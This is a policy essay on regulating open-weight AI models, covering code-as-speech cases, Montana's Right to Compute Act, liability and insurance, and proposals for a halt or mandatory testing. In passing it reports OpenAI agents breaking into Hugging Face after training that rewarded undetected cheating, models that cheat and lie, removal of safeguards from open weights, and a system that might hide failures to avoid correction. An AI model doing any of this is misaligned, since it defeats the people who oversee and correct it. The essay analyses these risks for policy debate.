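In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules covered encryption, and the State Department refused him permission for both the program and the paper describing it. He sued, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that the rules worked as a licensing scheme for publications, which American courts rarely tolerate. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. Judge Nelson replied in dissent that the basic function of such code is to control computers.

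People who cite *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* for the slogan "code is speech" tend to leave out that Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion on 30 September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. That panel never ruled. The opinion binds nobody, although other courts have borrowed its reasoning. In 2001, one of them agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

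Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that even an expert cannot read them, and that people use them to make a machine act rather than to communicate with each other. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who argued that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that this does not make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein generally supports open models and accepts that particular restrictions could still violate the rights of people who want to use them.

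Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a narrow rule serving a compelling government interest. Paradis reasons that a model's weights are data that encode a large body of human writing, and that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose that writing. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC. People can't read the weights directly, but they can't read the raw data on a compact disc either.

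Paradis argues persuasively that choosing the training text involves expression. But a rule that applied only to models capable of helping to build weapons would target what the weights do, regardless of the opinions they encode, and Rozenshtein's argument is stronger in that case. Paradis also thinks lawmakers can regulate hazardous uses and capabilities, and notes that laws touching on national security have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. So even if he is right about speech, a government with good evidence of catastrophic danger could probably restrict a release under a narrowly drawn rule.

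The courts have not settled when code counts as protected speech. In February 2026, an appeals court ruled in a case about files for 3D-printed guns, in an opinion by Krause (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not shown that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is protected automatically or must meet some further test. A company publishing weights could claim protection more easily under the first rule.

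Supporters of a halt have studied these cases too. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier development stopped. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, but they still expect courts to see a limit on open release as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting the text that a model produces, because a government free to control it could dictate what models may say. That protection covers users of closed models just as much, and does not by itself give anyone a right to download weights. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants libertarians to get beyond "code is speech" and find cases showing that creating and using frontier AI is protected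 expression.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana has written part of the libertarian case into law. Its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that limits the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes, and so infringes the rights to property and free expression, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This extends strict scrutiny from speech to computing resources. The Act defines these to include software, algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware, so a downloaded model probably qualifies.

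The Act protects much less than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government, so it could not stop the federal government from ordering a halt. It protects owning and using computing resources but does not expressly mention publishing them. A later legislature could repeal it. The compelling interests it lists include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisance from data centres. Mass-casualty attacks are not listed, but the list is open-ended and courts would probably include them.

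The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The original bill would also have required them to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human operation within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed that requirement.

### Nozick on risky acts

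None of this settles how a libertarian should treat an act that will probably harm nobody but might kill a great many people. Robert Nozick took up the general problem in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state. The strong individual rights he believed in are hard to apply to risk. If any chance of injuring someone violates that person's rights, nobody may drive a car, but if only actual injuries count, people may risk their neighbours' lives as long as nobody gets hurt.

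One solution is to let people take risks provided that they compensate whoever they hurt. Nozick saw that this would not always work, because some people could not afford to pay, and because when a dangerous act frightens everyone, those who escape injury get nothing for having lived in fear. He therefore accepted that people may prohibit some risky acts in advance.

But prohibition also restricts people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without an accident. To protect themselves, others may forbid him to drive, but they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe him compensation because driving is common and important in people's lives, and they would owe none to a man they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers.

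On this reasoning, a libertarian could accept a ban on releasing a model with catastrophic capabilities if the public compensated those it disadvantaged. A hospital that lost a model it depended on might receive subsidised access to a hosted one. Whether the developer deserved compensation would depend on whether its release was more like driving or Russian roulette. Publishing a small speech model is now an ordinary activity, like driving, but publishing a model that could help a stranger start a pandemic is closer to Russian roulette, even if the stranger is the one who causes the harm.

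Libertarians can object to that last comparison, since it makes the publisher answer for someone else's choice. Later in the book Nozick considers a principle under which nobody may forbid an act that is harmless unless the person doing it later decides to do wrong. If this also covered other people's decisions, it would protect publication, because weights on a server hurt no one until somebody misuses them. It would not cover harm that no person decides to cause, since the company training the system then has no later wrongdoer to blame. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July, for example. The Breakthrough Journal blames training that had rewarded undetected cheating, along with impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off.

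A libertarian also doesn't have to expect human extinction to take the problem seriously. The Breakthrough Journal's contributors say they have long supported technological progress, and they have little patience with talk of machines that want to destroy humanity. They still consider catastrophe a real risk, and they reject extinction as the standard for judging safety because a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

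### When the harm exceeds what the wrongdoer can pay

Most libertarians would rather rely on liability than on prohibition. If whoever causes harm must pay for it, companies have a reason to take care, and no official needs to approve anything. Sacks used this argument in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could face massive product liability if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

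The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds the company's worth. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $5 billion, a court cannot take more than that, and the shareholders' other wealth is normally out of reach. The company's expected loss is therefore $5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the expected damage.

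A company that cannot pay for all the damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. If a release would earn the company 50 million dollars, it gains by going ahead, even though the expected damage is 1 billion dollars. A safeguard that costs 100 million dollars and removes the danger entirely would benefit society, but installing it would save the company only 5 million dollars in expected liability. Raising the penalty changes nothing, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

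A company worth a trillion dollars would be liable for the full billion. Liability therefore deters the largest companies most and startups least, and revenue thresholds also exempt startups. Open release makes liability harder to enforce, because several strangers may have altered and passed on the weights before somebody uses the model in an attack. The victims would have to prove where the model came from and then persuade a court to blame its developer as well as the attacker. Even if they win, they may not be able to collect from a developer abroad.

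### Insurance, narrow rules and the power to enforce a halt

Libertarians have an answer that keeps officials out of the decision. The law could require developers to buy insurance before releasing a dangerous model, as most countries require of drivers. Because insurers would risk their own money, they would have good reason to examine the model and charge more for a careless release. If the developer in the example had to carry 50 billion dollars of cover, the expected payout would rise from 5 million dollars to 50 million. That is an improvement, but still only a twentieth of the expected damage, and no insurer could pay a trillion dollars. Nuclear power has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, but caps their total liability, and many libertarians regard the cap as a subsidy.

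The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the ceiling in 2024. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took, while the developer could still pay them. This depends on smaller accidents coming first, and on courts being able to estimate the harm from a disaster that did not happen. Some free-market groups want to reduce liability instead. The R Street Institute's *R Street suggests path for 'navigating' open-source AI debate* reports the group's call for "risk-tiered" liability protection, and the Manhattan Institute has proposed a safe harbour for open developers. Such protection can reward good practice, but it also reduces how much a developer stands to lose.

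A second reply is to regulate harmful acts rather than models. Brooks notes that courts already hold developers liable for software that facilitates piracy, and that export rules cover intrusion software and weapons control systems. He also wants to rely on the suppliers a weapon-maker needs, such as fertiliser sellers and DNA synthesis companies. Their checks work before the harm happens and do not limit what anyone may publish. These checks suit biological weapons better than cyberattacks, because an attacker who only needs a computer has no supplier to refuse him. Punishment also will not deter someone who expects to die or who works for a hostile government.

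The strongest libertarian objection is to the power the state would need to enforce a halt. Officials would have to know who owns large numbers of chips, inspect what those chips are doing and punish anyone who refuses. They would also decide when the emergency was over. A government might well exempt its own military, and the Breakthrough Journal notes that armed forces around the world are already building autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute considers the loss of liberty and innovation from restricting open models a greater risk at present than any security threat the models pose.

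Cato gives no estimate of either danger, so its ranking of them is a judgment. But the worry is legitimate. If a developer should not take even a small chance of irreversible disaster with other people's lives, neither should a legislature, which would be taking one if it created a power that nobody could later remove. This objection is stronger against an open-ended halt, which would require lasting surveillance of computing, than against a duty to test a few companies' most capable models, which would require much less. The more a libertarian fears the enforcer, the more reason they have to prefer the testing duty.

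### Freedom to keep weights closed

Deregulation would not necessarily produce more open models. Brooks recounts that OpenAI approved its open GPT-OSS model in August 2025 partly because it was behind the frontier, and released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might put future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. Both companies cited uncertain risks, but they made these decisions themselves. Brooks also admits that the cost of training may discourage companies from giving frontier models away.

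A libertarian has no grounds for forcing a company to publish its model, because an owner who may publish without permission may also keep the model private. Compulsory publication, which some people favour as a way to slow the race to the frontier, is itself regulation. It would take a company's property and, if Paradis is right that weights are speech, force the company to speak. Cato's demand that policy favour neither open nor closed models counts equally against banning open weights and requiring them. It is also hard to reconcile with the July signatories' request for public spending on computing power and datasets, and it rules out something like LAION's public laboratory if the laboratory is meant to give open models an advantage.

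Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, divides libertarians further because they disagree about whether ideas can be property. Montana's Act leaves patents, copyright and trade secrets untouched. A libertarian who accepts those rights, or who thinks customers should keep the contracts they sign, can support Anthropic in suing a company that distilled Claude to train a rival. A libertarian who rejects intellectual property will see only a competitor learning from a product it paid to use. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office regards Chinese distillation as a form of theft. Advocates of open models told Axios that acting on this view could restrict open weights in practice, even for developers who had not copied anyone.

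## The case for a halt

Advocates of a halt largely accept that stopping frontier AI would take intrusive new state powers. They want governments to use those powers anyway, because they think developers will otherwise build something much worse than an overbearing regulator. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers may soon build AI systems that no one can control.
2. No accepted method would show in advance that such a system was safe.
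3. People could not reverse the loss of control afterwards.
4. Competition prevents any one developer from stopping alone.
5. Governments therefore need to impose a halt that covers every developer and that they can enforce.

The conclusion also depends on the value judgment that people should not accept even a modest chance of permanently losing control. The most detailed defence is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They argue from a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leading figures, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the danger is far greater, but the paper's case does not depend on proving that.

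### The premises and their critics

Because a model's behaviour emerges from training, nobody can set its goals by hand. Scher and colleagues infer that a much more capable system might pursue aims its developers never intended, and they note that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to prevent it. Companies are nonetheless trying to build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated between 2028 and 2033, which could make further progress much faster.

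Critics who think superintelligence is distant, or who agree with David Sacks that companies exaggerate the danger, reject this first step. The July break-in at Hugging Face counts somewhat against them, because OpenAI's agents did something nobody had ordered. But people noticed and investigated the attack, so it was a failure of control but doesn't prove that a system had escaped control altogether.

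Supporters of mandatory testing, such as Amodei, are more optimistic about detecting danger, and think a developer can train a model, test it, and hold it back if the results are bad. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a middle course, in which countries would agree to pause once AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a pause that waits for evidence may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much more invasive monitoring.

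Other critics hope that AI will solve the problem by doing alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Anthropic has made this a focus, and OpenAI once had a team for it. Scher and colleagues argue that a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to help much, while a stronger one might not be trustworthy enough for people to rely on its help. They add that no company has published a detailed plan.

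People who trust trial and error, as Adam Thierer does, doubt that the first serious failure would be impossible to recover from. They expect smaller accidents to come first and developers to learn from them what to fix. Others expect defences to improve along with attacks. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be much cheaper than the defence, and that even where defenders eventually win, they may start too late. Small accidents have come first so far, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that a system that understood it would be corrected after a small failure might avoid one until correction was no longer possible.

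Two AI companies' accounts of their own pauses are evidence that competition makes stopping difficult. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. So a developer can stop for weeks, but would find stopping for years much harder. Both companies have a reason to stress how much pausing hurts them, since they want rules that would also bind their rivals.

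Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In mid-November, about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to demand a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. One of them, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, argued that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, OpenAI or China would pull ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. Sacks disagrees, at least about Anthropic and OpenAI, and told both companies to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission.

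A critic can also accept all four premises and still oppose a halt. Libertarians may fear whoever enforces a halt more than they fear the technology, and LAION expected that a slowdown would lead to progress being made in secret.

### Four proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known proposal and also the mildest, called for a six-month pause, with a government moratorium if laboratories did not adopt it quickly. It asked developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months would have been a very short time to meet that standard.

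The campaign group PauseAI sets no time limit on a halt. PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would forbid training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed, so the ban would be permanent if researchers never learned how to guarantee it. In the opening of a later version, PauseAI (2025) calls for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" rather than on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

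In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also warns of lost jobs and civil liberties, so people could sign without expecting extinction.

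The statement has attracted more than 134,000 signatures, perhaps partly because it specifies neither a technical limit nor an enforcer. A prohibition might also win public support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, includes a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited for the time being. But a poll on a campaign's own website is weak evidence of what voters would accept once they saw the drawbacks. The institute has not since accepted anything milder. When leaders at the United Nations called for pacing in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on the institute's behalf but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

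Scher and colleagues wrote a complete treaty, with commentary on each article, that supplies the details the statement leaves out. Their treaty adapts ideas from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already done, but at much greater length.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
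|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories did not act | After the pause, ideally with audited safety rules in place |
| PauseAI proposal, 2024 | Training of general systems with over 10²⁵ operations, over a trillion weights, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | No fixed term | An international agency under a UN-wide treaty | When safety can be guaranteed, which may be never |
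| Future of Life Institute Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Not specified | On scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large changes to older models, and research towards superintelligence | Unlimited, potentially decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

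### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that it used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

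This limit is a tenth of PauseAI's. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins and because methods keep improving, so the same computing power produces more capable models.

The agreement would set a separate limit for models that existed before it, banning further training above 10²³ operations. People could still fine-tune Kimi K3, or distil another model's answers into it, as long as they stayed below that limit and got approval for anything above 10²². Vaguer proposals leave open whether such work would be allowed.

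To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered facility. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do modest training but would struggle to reach the banned scale. At registered facilities, inspectors could use cameras, check power readings and rerun declared work to verify that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

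Limits on computing power would soon lose their effect if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would match a run of 10²⁴ today. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

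The proposed halt would restrict research itself. The coalition could prohibit research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including work on better AI chips or on ways to spread training across many small sites. Officials might interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

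The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and strong controls on misuse exist. But the council changes the agreement only by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the halt in force after the other thought it safe to end. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues value these obstacles because they prevent governments from weakening the rules under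 short-term pressure, but anyone worried about emergency powers outlasting the emergency would consider them a serious defect.

### Why open weights are a special problem

A halt is easiest to maintain when only a few organisations can break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, and frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. Officials can find such companies and order them to stop. When a developer publishes weights, anyone can download the result of the most expensive stage of training. Hugging Face, where many developers publish weights, had 8 million users by April 2025. People who download a model still need a lot of computing power to improve it substantially, but nobody has a list of who they are.

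The problem would get worse if researchers found a way to improve a finished model greatly with little further training, because anyone with public weights could then do it on a small cluster. It would also get worse if a public model became so good at AI research that running it would help people break the halt. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability. That judgment is less secure now, because by November 2026, according to Business Standard, AI was beginning to contribute to the research that produces more capable AI, and K3 had come close to the American frontier.

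*Protestors to Meta AI* (insideHPC, 2023) reports that protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023 to demand that it stop publishing its models' weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, said that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, planned to keep doing so. The invitation, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, argued that anyone could remove the safety measures from public weights.

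That was true, as thousands of altered models on Hugging Face have since shown. But the invitation also called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe", which was harder to defend. Removing a model's safeguards matters only if the model can do serious harm, and the models of 2023 were far less capable than those of 2026. The protesters' argument was stronger for the more capable models that Meta might publish later. Defenders of Meta replied that only an open approach could make the technology trustworthy, according to beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

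None of the four proposals bans publishing weights outright. The 2023 letter came closest to the subject when it called for systems to "track model leaks", a few weeks after LLaMA's weights had leaked. The Statement on Superintelligence and PauseAI's 2024 proposal do not mention weights. However, the agency PauseAI proposed would have to approve each deployment, and it could hardly exempt publishing weights, because that is the one form of deployment nobody can reverse.

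Scher and colleagues state that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights already released, so their proposal would prevent only large modifications to those weights. They do not say in their articles whether a developer may publish a new model that inspectors have allowed it to train. In a separate list of preparatory steps, they suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing models' ability to help with biological and similar weapons.

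The limits on chips would still affect people who use the largest open models. An unregistered cluster could have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, but K3's files take up 1,560 gigabytes. People would have to compress the model, run it slowly with some of the files in ordinary memory, or use a registered facility. Smaller models would fit easily. People could also fine-tune them without approval, including to remove safeguards, because fine-tuning them takes far fewer than 10²² operations.

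The draft is much stricter about methods. It forbids governments from assisting or sharing prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it, and requires them to stop anyone in their territory from doing it. James Landay wants developers to publish their training code and tools along with the weights, but under the draft, a researcher who found a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models could not publish it. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents American secrecy laws on nuclear weapons and the export rules on encryption that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court.

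Halt advocates disagree about how much openness to allow. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train small models and would leave existing weights in circulation. The signatories of the 2023 letter said they did not want to pause AI development in general. The protesters at Meta's office wanted the company to stop publishing weights, including those of models far less dangerous than the ones MIRI fears. PauseAI is stricter than Scher and colleagues on small models. It suggests requiring approval to train any model with more than about a billion weights, a size that fits on a phone. It would also consider limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms, enforced much as governments now enforce bans on illegal pornography.

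### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deprive people of benefits they might otherwise have had, and they expect losses for industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, for instance to discover drugs. This would preserve much of what hospitals and businesses do with AI today, but not what better general models might achieve. According to Business Standard, Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for chemistry and other fields, some of them at least ten times more efficient than published ones. A halt a few years earlier would have prevented that model's development.

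How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts. If alignment researchers succeed within ten years, people get most of the benefits late. Under PauseAI's rule, they might never get them, and patients who could have been cured would die in the meantime. A halt would also preserve the lead of whichever companies had the best models when it began, because no newcomer could train an equally good one. Open developers could not catch up unless one of those companies published its weights. So closed companies could benefit commercially from a halt, even though its main advocates are non-profits.

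The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also mention safeguards, such as giving the authorities narrow powers and sharing control among countries. Their comparison is strongest against critics who think developers will keep control of superintelligence. The main argument for a halt rests on the premise that nobody can control it, in which case the danger is extinction rather than rule by a few people. The chip limit would affect almost no private individuals, but researchers would face interviews and career monitoring for as long as the halt lasted.

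Some states may refuse to join a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one. Other governments have asked for less. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed talks on managing AI risks but said the aim was "not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, and think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure almost all other states to join.

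Enforcement raises a practical question about whether inspectors could detect every violation, and the use of force also raises a question of principle. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as aggression, but a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might retaliate. Supporters of the draft must therefore accept some risk of war to reduce the risk from AI.

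Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest on judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Ben Brooks opposes restricting open models on evidence that people can have so little confidence in.

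Scher and colleagues reply that regulators of nuclear power and other industries already require strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can do that for superintelligence. Governments still have to decide without such figures, and ignoring the risk until someone can measure it would mean treating it as zero.

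Even a reliable estimate of the danger would not show how much a halt would reduce it. Suppose a halt cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 but added a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war with a state that refused to join. Most people who accepted those numbers would probably choose the halt. Someone who put the original danger at 0.1 per cent would have good reason to refuse, because the halt would risk nuclear war to reduce a much smaller threat.

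## The case for testing and pacing without a halt

Dario Amodei takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously but opposes a halt. He thinks companies can build powerful AI safely if governments require them to test it and the leading companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up. On this view, the rules for a model should depend on its capabilities, regardless of whether its developer publishes the weights or sells access. OpenAI's leaders, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies and several state legislators also want some form of pacing. Amodei, who heads a company that sells closed models, has made the most detailed proposal.

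### Anthropic's position on open weights

Amodei's statement of 27 July, published by Anthropic, describes two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also worries, though less, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these respects, because developers can hardly monitor or restrict their use.

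Banning American companies from using Chinese open models would reduce neither danger. As Amodei points out, an attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business, so the ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He asks for three other measures.

He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. China makes few such chips, so he expects a shortage of computing power to keep its models behind. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need. Both measures would hit open models hard because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, though neither measure singles out open weights.

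Third, he asks for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared such tests to aircraft certification. Government or licensed private testers would examine a model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then have a dangerous release "blocked or reversed". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal covered only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations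 and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Those limits fall short of the promise to test every sufficiently capable model. A small company could train a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distillation, and publish it without a test. Anthropic proposed reviewing the limits at least once a year and eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on capability. But if the financial thresholds stayed, the small company would still be exempt.

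In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a serious case for regulating large companies rather than models. They point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a rule based on the model alone soon goes out of date. Regulating the company works well when it hosts its own model. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, others supply the software and computing power, and rules that bind only the developer do not apply to them.

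Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, a condition that matters more for open models than for closed ones. He says even the Chinese government would need to take part, and he thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules among democracies cannot be enough, and proposes an authority with wider legitimacy that could certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

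If China stayed out of the testing, an American developer whose model failed would have to keep the weights private while anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model. The test might then mainly weaken American open developers. Amodei also needs China to cooperate on testing while he asks the US government to deny it chips. Rivals have signed arms-control treaties before, but the chip controls give China a reason to ask for something in return.

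### One test, two results

A neutral test can affect open and closed developers very differently. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions whose answers would help somebody build a weapon, and without safeguards it answers 40 usefully. On the developer's servers, filters and account checks reduce that number to 2. If the law allows up to 5, the developer may sell access. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing, so testers should count all 40 when deciding whether the weights may be published, and the same limit would forbid the release.

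A regulator could remove the difference by ignoring safeguards. But a limit of 5 would then also forbid a hosted service that is reasonably safe in practice, and a limit high enough to allow the service would let the developer give the dangerous answers to everyone. A better standard is how much danger remains after release. This standard is neutral in principle, but open developers will fail it more often as their models improve. Because publication is irreversible and users may later make the model more capable, a cautious regulator would also want a wider margin of safety before allowing it.

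If testers assume that users will strip the safeguards from an open model, they should also consider how often users get around a closed model's filters and how likely thieves are to steal its weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks frontier developers to protect their weights against attackers inside and outside the company. A test that gave closed developers full credit for weak protection would unfairly favour them.

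An open developer whose model failed the test could still host it on its own servers, as Moonshot already does with K3. A university without the servers to run a public service would not have that option. Some people oppose any rule with such results, but thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risk and also let anyone publish any open model, whatever officials learn about it. That seems right if publishing a model can ever cause a catastrophe. But a capability test alone does not show how much a particular release would add to what people can already download.

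### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Testing does not necessarily slow anyone down, because a company could keep passing tests while its models improved faster than people could learn to control them. The employees who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July worried about this. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society might need "the option to buy time". No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the employees asked Washington to help create a way to slow down together.

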